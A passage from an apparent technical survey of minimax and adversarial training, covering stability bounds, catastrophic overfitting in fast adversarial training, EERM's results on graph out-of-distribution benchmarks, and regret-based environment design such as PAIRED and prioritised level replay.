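Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, analyse overfitting in minimax training through stability. A training method is $\epsilon$-stable if replacing one training example changes the learner's expected loss by at most $\epsilon$, for any example and any setting of the adversary. When $\epsilon$ is small, the learner cannot have memorised much about any single example. They prove that, with an $\epsilon$-stable method, the learner's worst-case risk is on average at most $\epsilon$ higher on new data than on the training data.

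They compare simultaneous updates, in which both sides take one gradient step, with a method that finds the adversary's best response before every learner step. For an adversary with a strongly concave problem and step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, the bounds after $T$ steps on $n$ examples grow roughly as

$$\frac{T^{a/(a+1)}}{n},\qquad a_{\text{simultaneous}}=\ell c(r+1),\qquad a_{\text{best response}}=\ell c\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}+1\right).$$

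Here $c$ sets the learner's step size, $r^2$ is the ratio of the adversary's step size to the learner's, and $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradients can change. $\kappa$ is large when the adversary's problem is nearly flat in some direction, so a small change in the learner can move the adversary's best response a long way. With $\ell c=1$, $r=1$ and $\kappa=10$, the powers of $T$ in the two bounds are 2/3 and 6/7. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, the second bound is about six times the first.

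A higher upper bound does not prove that the actual error is higher, so Farnia and Ozdaglar also ran experiments with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. With one adversary step per learner step, the training and test values of the objective stayed close together. With 100 adversary steps, a considerable gap opened after 30,000 of the 100,000 iterations. The 100-step version also used a learning rate five times higher for the adversary, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

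Their theory favours simultaneous updates only in some cases. In a version of the $xy$ game, the training data consist of 1,000 vectors $z$ with a true mean of zero, and the objective is $w^\top(z-\theta)$ for a learner $w$ and an adversary $\theta$. The gap between the true and training risks is $w$ multiplied by the error in the sample mean. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards in this game, so $w$ and the gap both grow. In the experiment, the gap grew exponentially for 15,000 iterations, until the parameters reached a limit the researchers had set.

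For EERM, these results conflict with the earlier advice to update the generators several times per learner step. More updates bring the generators closer to their best response, which helps convergence but may make the learner depend more on the particular training graph. When the adversary's problem is not concave, as in EERM, Farnia and Ozdaglar still give a bound for simultaneous updates with shrinking steps, but not for exact best responses, because a small change in the learner can change the best response abruptly.

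### A small generalisation gap can hide a poor learner

Researchers usually measure overfitting by the generalisation gap, the risk on new data minus the risk on the training data. In ordinary training, a learner with a small gap and the lowest possible training risk is close to the best available. *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) shows that this reasoning can fail when an adversary responds to the whole training set.

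In their example, the learner chooses a number $w$ between 0 and 1. Once the adversary has made its best response, the risk on new data is $\tfrac12w^2-w$, which is lowest at $w=1$, where it equals −0.5. On the training data, the adversary can also exploit the sampling error in the average of the examples. If $g$ is that error in units of its standard deviation, the training risk is

$$\tfrac12w^2-w+\tfrac12g^2w.$$

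Suppose the error is one standard deviation, so $g=1$. The training risk is then lowest at $w=0.5$, where it is −0.125 and the risk on new data is −0.375. The generalisation gap is −0.25, so the learner appears to do better on new data than in training, but its risk on new data is still 0.125 above the best achievable. This happens because the adversary inflates the training risk, which leads the learner to choose too small a $w$. More data would not solve the problem, because in this construction the adversary's range grows with the sample. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that the learner's risk exceeds the best achievable by at least 0.02 on average.

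They propose measuring the shortfall itself, which they call the primal gap: the learner's risk on new data minus the lowest risk that any learner could achieve there. When the adversary's problem is concave, their bound on how much this quantity grows between training and new data includes a term proportional to

$$\frac{C_e}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C_e$ is the largest distance from zero of the adversary's best parameters on any training set. A more powerful adversary can exploit more of the accidents in a sample, and the bound grows accordingly.

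The usual gap is still reliable for the kind of adversarial training that Rice and colleagues studied, where the adversary responds to each image separately and an image's worst-case loss does not depend on the rest of the sample. EERM's generators maximise the variance of risks over whole graphs, and one edited edge can affect the predictions for several nodes. The generators' best response therefore cannot be computed node by node, and a small gap is weaker evidence that the learner is good.

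The bound is of little use for EERM. A softmax gives an edit a probability of exactly 1 only if its score is infinitely far above the others, so $C_e$ is infinite when the best response is to make a particular edit every time. Capping the scores would make $C_e$ finite, but the theorem would still assume independent examples, while the nodes of a graph are linked. The theorem also concerns new data from the training distribution, while EERM is meant to handle different distributions.

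### Resisting only the adversary used in training

An adversary that is too weak causes a different failure, in which the learner defeats one way of searching for harmful changes without becoming robust to the changes themselves. The clearest case comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image by $\delta$ in a single step:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

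Each colour value moves by the full limit $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops being a useful guide to harmful changes.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional change $\delta$ can range from 0 to 1 and the resulting loss is $0.1+4\delta(1-\delta)$. The loss slopes upwards at $\delta=0$, so a single full step goes to $\delta=1$, where the loss is only 0.1. An adversary that takes steps of 0.25 stops at $\delta=0.5$, where the loss is 1.1. Training only against the single step does not penalise this higher loss between the endpoints.

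In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called the resulting collapse catastrophic overfitting. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several versions of the single-step attack and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The third column of the table, calculated from the update rule, gives the share of colour values that the attack changes by the full 8/255 if we ignore the limits of the colour scale.

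| Starting point | Step size | Changes at the limit | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 100% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The two versions that always made the largest allowed change to the images produced classifiers with no resistance to PGD attacks. The other two also trained the learner on smaller changes, which makes it harder for the learner to do well only on the largest ones. Accuracy on original images did not reveal the failure, since one of the failed classifiers had the highest accuracy.

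Wong and colleagues also rescued the two failing versions by stopping training early. These versions reached 38.9% and 40.4% accuracy under PGD, but their accuracy on original images fell to about 71%. Training against a seven-step PGD adversary gave 50.7% accuracy under attack but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 for the single-step methods.

This failure looks different from robust overfitting. In an experiment from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came suddenly, at around epoch 13. Accuracy under PGD fell on the test images, while accuracy under FGSM rose on both the training and the test images. The classifier had therefore learned a defence that generalised to new images but worked only against FGSM. Testing with PGD, a stronger attack, revealed the problem, which holding out more images would not have done.

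Later remedies include choosing starting points from earlier epochs and training the model so that its gradients at original and altered images agree. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several of these remedies and concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. The problem is still a standard test for fast methods. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse.

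EERM's learner could not mask gradients in the same way, because REINFORCE uses the values of the risks and needs no gradient with respect to the edges. The learner could still become robust to only a narrow set of edits if the generators learn slowly or settle on similar graphs. The earlier check of training new generators against the frozen learner is more demanding if the new generators can make five edits per node instead of one, or if they are rewarded for high loss. A learner with equal risks against the old generators can still have a high risk against an adversary with a different reward.

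Even a thorough search covers only its own perturbation set, and a model that is robust to those perturbations may not be robust to other changes. For example, Volpi and colleagues' classifiers had lower accuracy on USPS digits.

### Choosing the settings on a validation environment

The researcher usually chooses the number of generators, the edit budget and $\beta$ by training with several settings and keeping the one that does best on validation data. If the validation data come from the training environment, a spurious feature is as useful there as it was in training, so the comparison tends to favour settings that let the learner use it.

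The table illustrates this with the two-feature example from Wu and colleagues. It lists the weights that EERM's objective gave the spurious feature when the environmental effect followed a standard normal distribution, and adds the resulting risk on three kinds of validation data.

| $\beta$ | Weight on the spurious feature | Risk in environments like those in training | Risk when the effect is 2.5 | Risk when the effect is 10 |
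|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | **0.67** | 1.14 | 9.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 5.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.117 | 0.81 | **0.88** | 2.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.89 | 0.91 | **1.24** |

Validating on familiar environments selects $\beta=1$, which gives nearly the same learner as ERM. Validating on an environment with an effect of 2.5 selects $\beta=0.01$, and validating on one with an effect of 10 selects $\beta=0.001$. When tested where the effect is 10, the three learners have risks of 9.46, 2.17 and 1.24, respectively. These differences come only from the validation data, because the training method and training data are the same in all three cases.

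Wu and colleagues used validation data from outside the training environment in all their tests:

| Dataset | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora and Amazon-Photo | One artificial environment | A second | Eight others |
| Twitch-Explicit (friendships between users) | One regional network | A second | Five others |
| Facebook-100 (university networks) | Three universities | Cornell and Yale | Penn, Brown and Texas |
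| Elliptic (Bitcoin transactions) | Five snapshots | The next five | The last 33 |
| OGB-Arxiv | Papers before 2011 | 2011 to 2014 | 2014 to 2020 |

This is a sensible way to choose settings for unfamiliar data, but it weakens the claim that EERM needs only one environment. For instance, the learner trained on a single regional Twitch network, but its settings could be chosen using labels from another. Someone with those labels could also add the second network to the training data and use V-REx to compare the two real environments directly.

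Other researchers use different rules to choose settings. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses three: an OOD validation set for two datasets, hold-one-out cross-validation for two others, and data from the training environments for the DomainBed benchmark. In hold-one-out cross-validation, the researcher leaves out each training environment in turn and keeps the settings that do best on the omitted ones. This needs at least two environments, so it cannot be used when the only labelled data are a single graph. Scores obtained under different rules are not directly comparable, because an OOD validation set gives the researcher information about shifts that the training data may not contain.

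The stopping point is also a setting, and Rice and colleagues chose it in each run by finding the lowest error on the test images. This makes 43.2% a slightly optimistic estimate of the error that early stopping achieves on CIFAR-10. The bias is probably small compared with the 8.2-point rise in error by the end of training, but it could matter more when comparing methods that differ by a point or two.

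Trying many settings also risks choosing one that just happens to suit the validation environment. The values that Wu and colleagues tried for the edit budget, $\beta$ and the number of generator updates allow 30 combinations, before counting the learning rates. If all 30 were equally good in general, but their scores in the validation environment varied independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would look about two points better than it is. Averaging over several validation environments would reduce this error, but using a network larger than the Twitch validation network, which has 7,126 users, would not, because all the users would still belong to the same environment.

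## What tests on prediction tasks show

Wu and colleagues found that EERM did better than ERM in most of the tests on their six datasets. In later comparisons, EERM often did worse than ERM, and it ran out of memory on the larger graphs.

### EERM's original tests

For Cora and Amazon-Photo, Wu and colleagues made artificial labels and spurious features, so they knew which features were invariant. One randomly initialised GNN computed the labels from the original node features and the graph. Another computed spurious features from the labels and a number identifying the environment. The learner received both the original and the spurious features. Wu and colleagues changed the environment number to produce the training graph, the validation graph and the eight test graphs.

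The learner was a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple GNN that averages features over each node and its neighbours. It was more accurate on both datasets when trained with EERM than with ERM, including when other types of GNN generated the data. After training, Wu and colleagues removed the spurious features and measured accuracy on the training graph again. Accuracy fell much more for the network trained with ERM, which is good evidence that EERM had reduced its reliance on those features.

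EERM's generators edit only edges, but a GCN cannot weight a node's own features separately from its neighbours' features, so the edits also disturb the spurious signal. The tests on these two datasets did not include a model that can weight the two separately.

The other four datasets contain real differences between graphs. Wu and colleagues first checked that the regional user networks in Twitch-Explicit differed. They found that GNNs trained with ERM had a much lower AUC in a new region than on held-out users from the training region. With three types of GNN, EERM had a higher AUC than ERM in most cases, by up to 7.0%.

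On Facebook-100, the task was to sort users into two classes. The table gives test accuracy after training on three different sets of universities.

| Training universities | Penn: ERM | Penn: EERM | Brown: ERM | Brown: EERM | Texas: ERM | Texas: EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Caltech, Amherst | 50.48% | 50.64% | 54.53% | 56.73% | 53.23% | 55.57% |
| Bingham, Duke, Princeton | 50.17% | 50.67% | 50.43% | 52.76% | 50.19% | 53.82% |
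| WashU, Brandeis, Carnegie | 50.83% | 51.52% | 54.61% | 55.15% | 56.25% | 56.12% |

EERM was more accurate than ERM in eight of the nine comparisons, and its average gain over all nine was 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.6 points on Texas, which is the 7.2% relative improvement that Wu and colleagues highlight. That gain is smaller than the standard deviations of the two methods' results, which were 5.8 and 4.9 points. Accuracy on Penn stayed below 52%, and guessing would give 50% if the two classes were equally common. The choice of training universities mattered more than the method on Texas, where ERM's best result was higher than any of EERM's.

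On Elliptic, the learner had to find illicit Bitcoin transactions. The F1 score combines the share of flagged transactions that are illicit with the share of illicit transactions that the learner flags. EERM raised it by an average of 9.6% with the GNN GraphSAGE and 10.0% with GPR-GNN. Wu and colleagues do not state whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. Both training methods did worse after the seventh of nine test periods, when a dark market shut down. EERM's edited copies of earlier transaction networks are unlikely to reflect such an event.

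The clearest gains on real data came from predicting the subjects of later papers in OGB-Arxiv.

| Test papers | GraphSAGE: ERM | GraphSAGE: EERM | GPR-GNN: ERM | GPR-GNN: EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 42.09% | 41.55% | 47.25% | 49.88% |
| 2016–2018 | 39.92% | 40.36% | 45.07% | 48.59% |
| 2018–2020 | 36.72% | 38.95% | 41.53% | 44.88% |

With GPR-GNN, EERM was 2.6 to 3.5 points more accurate than ERM, a gain several times the standard deviations of about 0.5. With GraphSAGE, it was half a point less accurate than ERM on the earliest test papers and 2.2 points more accurate on the latest, as one might expect if robustness matters more as the data change. But switching from GraphSAGE to GPR-GNN raised ERM's accuracy by about 5 points in every period, more than EERM did with either network.

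### What caused the improvement

The main experiments compare EERM with only one other training method, ERM. Unlike ERM, EERM trains on edited graphs, penalises the variance of the risks across those graphs and chooses the edits adversarially. Training on edited graphs might help on its own, as a form of data augmentation.

The most informative control would make random edits while keeping the variance penalty and the number of edits per node the same. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes this control. It is therefore unclear whether the adversary helps, especially since the generators may learn so slowly that their edits stay close to random. If random edits worked as well, the generators' score matrices, which take up a lot of memory, would be unnecessary.

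*Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares ERM, EERM and DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training, on EERM's six datasets. But DropEdge adds no edges and has no variance penalty, so comparing it with EERM cannot isolate the effect of the adversary.

The paper's own method, GTrans, adjusts the test graph for a trained GNN instead of generating training environments. It changes node features and existing edges so that the GNN's representations stay stable when random edges are removed. The paper reports that GTrans did best in most of its tests and improved on the best alternative by up to 2.8% under distribution shift.

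A method called FLOOD would be a closer counterpart to EERM. According to Wang and colleagues, it applies the variance penalty to randomly augmented graphs. Comparing the two with the same number and kind of edits would come close to the missing control, but Wang and colleagues did not test FLOOD.

The Facebook-100 training data came from three universities, so Wu and colleagues could also have applied V-REx directly to the three real networks. This control would have shown whether generated environments add anything to real ones, but they report results only for ERM and EERM.

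### EERM in the GOOD benchmark

In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) tested ten methods on 11 graph datasets, five of which involve labelling nodes. For covariate shift, they put different domains, such as universities or publication years, in the training and test data. For concept shift, they associated each domain with particular labels and changed the association between training and test. They used out-of-distribution validation data to select the trained models for the out-of-distribution tests.

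The table gives the results on the node-labelling datasets. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Dataset and source of shift | Covariate: ERM | Covariate: EERM | Concept: ERM | Concept: EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, word diversity | 64.86 | 61.98 | 64.60 | 63.09 |
| Cora, number of links | 56.30 | 56.88 | 60.54 | 58.38 |
| OGB-Arxiv, publication year | 71.08 | Out of memory | 67.32 | Out of memory |
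| OGB-Arxiv, number of links | 58.91 | Out of memory | 62.99 | Out of memory |
| CBAS, colour | 76.00 | 52.86 | 82.36 | 64.29 |
| Twitch, language | 48.95 | 51.34 | 57.32 | 51.94 |
| WebKB, university | 14.29 | 24.61 | 27.83 | 27.83 |

EERM did better than ERM in three of the ten tests it completed, equally well in one and worse in six. Its largest gain was 10.3 points on WebKB, which involves sorting university web pages into five classes. EERM had the best score of the nine methods in that test.

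The largest losses, of 23 and 18 points, were on CBAS, an artificial dataset in which a node's label depends on the pattern of edges around it. Gui and colleagues attached 80 small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random network. The label records whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses, and the node's colour is the misleading feature. Editing edges can destroy a house but leaves the labels unchanged, so EERM probably trained on many wrong labels. Accuracy on familiar data also fell, from 89.3% to 67.6% in the covariate test and from 89.8% to 78.3% in the concept test, which supports this explanation. It should have stayed high if EERM had kept the information about the houses and only failed to discourage the use of colour.

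Gui and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE can learn to generate environments, but that this adversarial training is difficult and needs improvement.

V-REx, which used the benchmark's environment labels, had almost no effect on node labelling. Its score was within 0.1 points of ERM's in 12 of the 14 tests, and its largest gain was 1.1 points. The design of the concept tests may partly explain this. Gui and colleagues gave the training environments similar associations between domain and label so that the change in the test data would be large, which leaves little difference between the training environments for a variance penalty to reduce.

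### A second test with artificial spurious features

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024) introduces another method, CaNet, and uses EERM as one of the baselines. The comparison is not independent, because Qitian Wu and Junchi Yan worked on both methods.

CaNet leaves the graph unchanged. At each layer of the network, it estimates how strongly each node belongs to each of several pseudo-environments, and each pseudo-environment has its own branch. A penalty keeps the estimates close to an even split, which discourages them from depending on the node's features.

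The tests on three citation networks kept the original subject labels and added artificial spurious features. Unlike EERM's original tests, they used validation data from the familiar environments to choose the trained model. The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar data for a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Mixup, another baseline, trains on blends of pairs of examples.

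| Method | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3% | 91.1% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Mixup | 92.8% | 92.9% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| EERM | 83.0% | 91.8% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| CaNet | 96.1% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

With a GCN, EERM gained 8.7 points on Cora, which agrees with its original results on artificial features. However, Mixup gained 18.5 points in the same setting without an adversary, and replacing the GCN with a GAT gained 16.8. With a GAT, EERM gained only 0.7 points on Cora and did 8.5 points worse than ERM on Citeseer.

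EERM also lost 2 to 6 points on familiar data in all four cases. Some loss is expected when a learner stops using a spurious feature that helps in training, but accuracy on unfamiliar data did not improve on Citeseer.

EERM ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card when tested on Pubmed, the third network. Pubmed has 19,717 papers, so the scores and gradients of five generators alone would take about 15.6 GB.

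### Real and generated environments compared

Wang and colleagues tested their own methods, CIA and CIA-LRA, on four of GOOD's node-labelling datasets. Both methods align the representations of nodes with the same label. The table gives average accuracy over six tests for each kind of shift. V-REx and CIA used the benchmark's environment labels.

| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
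|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74% | 59.57% | 57.52% | 60.75% |
| V-REx | 58.46% | 59.83% | 57.62% | 60.98% |
| CIA | 59.68% | 60.89% | 58.38% | 61.83% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94% | 63.03% | 59.79% | 65.31% |

The variance penalty alone (V-REx) raised the average by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The largest gain was under covariate shift with a GAT, and nearly all of it came from two datasets, CBAS and WebKB, where V-REx's results had standard deviations of 2.9 and 8.3 points. CIA-LRA gained 2.3 to 4.6 points, which fits the theory that comparing losses gives a GNN too little guidance, though these figures come from the researchers who designed CIA-LRA.

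EERM has no average because it again ran out of memory on OGB-Arxiv. With a GAT, it did worse than ERM in seven of the eight tests it completed, by as much as 13.6 points. Its large gain on WebKB also disappeared. With a GCN, its accuracy in the WebKB covariate test was 16.2%, compared with 16.1% for ERM. To save memory and time, Wang and colleagues used seven generated graphs instead of GOOD's ten, and one adversarial update instead of five. This weaker adversary may have affected the results, although EERM's results in GOOD were also mixed.

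Wang and colleagues also tested EERM with CIA in place of the variance penalty, keeping the generated environments. With this test and their other results, we can separate the effect of the penalty from that of the environments. The table gives accuracy with a GAT, averaged over the two kinds of shift.

| Method | Environments | Penalty | Cora, links | Cora, words | CBAS | WebKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
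| ERM | Not used | None | 58.3% | 64.1% | 69.9% | 28.6% |
| V-REx | Real | Variance | 58.6% | 64.1% | 70.1% | 30.8% |
| EERM | Generated | Variance | 47.3% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 29.4% |
| EERM with CIA | Generated | CIA | 57.3% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 29.5% |
| CIA | Real | CIA | 59.5% | 65.2% | 71.9% | 33.4% |

The environments seem to matter more than the variance penalty, though Wang and colleagues take the improvement from CIA as a sign that the penalty limits methods like EERM. Averaged over the four columns, using real environments instead of generated ones raised accuracy by 7.1 points with the variance penalty and by 4.0 points with CIA. Replacing the variance penalty with CIA raised accuracy by 4.7 points in generated environments and by 1.6 points in real ones.

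Real environments have an advantage here because Gui and colleagues designed them to show the kind of change found in the test data. EERM is meant for data without environment labels, where V-REx and CIA cannot be used. But ERM doesn't need environment labels either, and it did better than both versions of EERM in three of the four columns.

Other methods also did worse here than in their developers' tests. GTrans and CaNet each completed 16 tests across the two types of GNN. GTrans did worse than ERM in all of them. CaNet did better than ERM in eight, but by at most 3.1 points, whereas its gain on Cora with artificial features had been 21.8 points. Developers' tests of their own methods, including those of CIA-LRA, are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods will do elsewhere.

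### Whether the benchmarks test spurious features

Results on images have been similar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created the DomainBed benchmark, found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as methods designed for OOD generalisation. *Context is Environment* (Gupta et al., 2023), which Lopez-Paz co-wrote, also concludes from DomainBed and two later sets of benchmarks that no method convincingly outperforms ERM.

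Poor test results count against invariant learning only if the tests penalise the use of spurious features, and a mild shift between training and test data may not. Suppose an invariant feature predicts the label 80% of the time everywhere, while a spurious feature is right 95% of the time in training and 85% in the test. A learner that uses the spurious feature scores higher in the test than one that uses only the invariant feature, so the benchmark rewards the reliance that invariant learning is supposed to remove. The ranking reverses only if the spurious feature's accuracy falls below 80%.

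GOOD's covariate tests are designed not to contain such a reversal. The domain feature that changes is unrelated to the label, and the relation between inputs and labels is meant to stay the same. Accuracy may therefore fall because the inputs are unfamiliar, even if no spurious feature is involved. Some of the tests also leave little room for improvement. When the publication year changed on OGB-Arxiv, ERM's accuracy was 72.7% on familiar papers and 71.1% on unfamiliar ones.

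Tests in which a known spurious feature fails badly are more informative about invariance. V-REx does far better than ERM on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses, and the most direct evidence for EERM also comes from tests with artificial spurious features. However, benchmark design cannot explain all of EERM's poor results, because EERM did 18 points worse than ERM on the CBAS concept test, which includes a misleading colour.

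Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation, that invariant methods discard too much information about the environment. Suppose a shape rule is right 75% of the time everywhere, while a colour rule is right 90% of the time in some environments and 10% in others. An invariant learner uses only shape and is right 75% of the time. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they agree on 70% of examples in the first kind of environment and 30% in the second. A learner given enough unlabelled examples from a new environment can use the agreement rate to identify which kind it is. It can then follow the colour rule in the first kind and reverse it in the second, and be right 90% of the time.

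In-context risk minimisation trains a model to predict using earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment. The paper introducing it reports significant improvements on unfamiliar data. The method needs a series of inputs from the new environment. It also needs training environments varied enough to teach the model what to look for, and a single training graph does not provide that variety.

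Whether a robust objective helps can also depend on the type of model. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) simulated a regression problem with three training environments and compared methods by mean integrated squared error, which measures how far a fitted curve lies from its target. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had an error of 6.97 with ordinary training and 2.25 when they minimised the highest risk across the environments. A neural network trained with group distributionally robust optimisation, which has the same worst-case goal, had an error of 11.88. A neural network may therefore perform poorly because it is difficult to train, even when the objective is sound.

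## Generated environments for training agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward from one attempt. A generator can train such an agent by building the environments it acts in, called levels. For instance, it might place the walls of a maze or set the friction in a simulator.

Wrong labels are less of a problem here than for EERM, because the simulator measures the agent's return in each new level. But a generator can build a level that no agent could solve.

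### Why minimising the return fails

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) considers a designer who lets an algorithm set some features of an environment during training, such as the positions of obstacles. Domain randomisation sets these features at random, which rarely produces long corridors or other structures that a real maze would have. An adversary with a worst-case reward sets them to minimise the agent's return. In a maze, the surest way to do that is to wall off the goal, but the agent then learns nothing because every action earns the same return.

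The same thing happened when Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary applied forces to its joints. They limited the adversary's strength at first and raised it over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

To fix this, they propose rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets. The table shows three made-up mazes, scored with the reward from later experiments by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. The agent earns $1-T/250$ for reaching the goal after $T$ steps and nothing if it fails to reach it within 250 steps.

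| Level | Best possible return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Winding maze | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the return chooses the walled-off goal, while one that maximises regret chooses the winding maze, the only level where the agent has much to learn. EERM's reward would do no better than the worst-case reward, because it also favours the walled-off goal. With two generators, the variance of the returns is 0.15 for the open room and the winding maze, but 0.19 for the open room and the walled-off goal. This impossible level is an extreme case of the unequal noise that misleads a variance penalty in prediction tasks.

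### PAIRED

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent they want to make robust, an antagonist that attempts the same levels, and an adversary that builds them. One round has four steps:

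1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update to raise this number, and the protagonist updates to lower it.

If the antagonist's best return in the winding maze is 0.60, the estimated regret is 0.50, slightly below the true value of 0.60. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimate is zero, whether the level is impossible or just too hard for both. The adversary therefore gets no reward for walling off the goal, but it also gets none for a solvable level that the antagonist cannot solve.

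The regret estimate is also highest for the easiest level that the protagonist fails. Suppose it fails two levels, and the antagonist solves one in 50 steps and the other in 150. The first gives a regret of 0.8 and the second 0.4. Once the protagonist has learned the first level, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the levels should become more difficult as the agents improve.

Two theorems support the method. The first applies to tasks where the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of returns within either group. In these tasks, if some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, then so does any policy that minimises the worst-case regret. The maze reward above does not have a large enough gap, because a success on the last few steps earns hardly more than a failure. The gap would be large enough only if every success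 took less than half the time limit.

The second theorem describes the end of training. At a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist minimises the worst-case regret if the antagonist and the adversary are also making their best joint response to it. Without this joint condition, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. They acknowledge that training several networks together does not always converge, so neither result guarantees a robust agent in practice.

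In the experiments, the mazes that PAIRED generated became more complex during training. The researchers then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In a spiral labyrinth, agents succeeded in 40% of trials after training with PAIRED, 10% with an adversary that minimised the return and 0% with random levels. In a branching maze with dead ends, they succeeded in 18% of trials after training with PAIRED and 0% with either of the other methods. Each figure comes from only five training runs, with ten trials per run.

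### Replaying random levels

Later tests were less favourable to PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on PAIRED, note that the original tests gave the random baseline up to 25 blocks per maze. When they allowed both methods 50 blocks, agents trained on random levels did better than agents trained on PAIRED's. The size of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore be partly due to the number of blocks.

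PAIRED has been compared with prioritised level replay, which has no trained generator. This method produces random levels, scores each one by how much the agent seems likely to learn from it, and keeps the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. In the experiments, the agent trained on a level from the buffer about half the time, and otherwise on a new random level. The buffer lets the agent train again on old levels if it starts to forget them, whereas EERM's learner cannot return to earlier graphs.

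Jiang and colleagues treat the buffer as an adversary that maximises regret and analyse the equilibrium of the resulting game. If a share $p$ of the training levels comes from this adversary and the rest are random, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p),$$

where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. With $p=0.95$ it is 0.1, and with $p=1$ it is zero. This led them to an odd-looking change to the method, in which the agent still attempts new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from replayed ones.

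They tested the methods on eight unfamiliar mazes and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, where the agent had trained on simpler tracks.

| Method | Average return, mazes | Average return, tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| Adversary that minimises return | 0.0 | Not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Replay, learning from all levels | 0.5 | 408 |
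| Replay, learning from replayed levels only | 0.6 | 534 |

Agents that learned only from replayed levels did best, even though they made half as many updates as agents that learned from all levels. PAIRED did worse than training on random levels in both tasks. In the driving task, its adversary exploited small differences between the two agents and built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Eventually the protagonist could no longer drive even the original, easier tracks.

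These results are relevant to EERM, whose tests lack a comparison with random edits. For agents, random generation followed by careful selection beat a generator trained by reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, in which case random search would find high-regret levels quickly. They expect random search to work less well when the space of possible levels is much larger. However, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED, which trains its generator, performed about as well as replay methods after changes that included bonuses to keep the adversary and both agents exploring.

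### Learnability

Replay methods also need to estimate regret. One common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus the return its value network predicts. If the agent reliably earns 0.9 in a level but the network predicts 0.5, the estimate is 0.4, although there is almost nothing left to learn. If the agent has never solved a level and the network correctly predicts a return of zero, the estimate is also zero, although the regret may be large.

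Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested such scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor, using 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. The score based on the highest return did not correlate with how much the robot could learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the robot solved it. A second common score, based on how far returns exceed the network's predictions, was only weakly related to how much the robot could learn. Both scores therefore led the robot to spend much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

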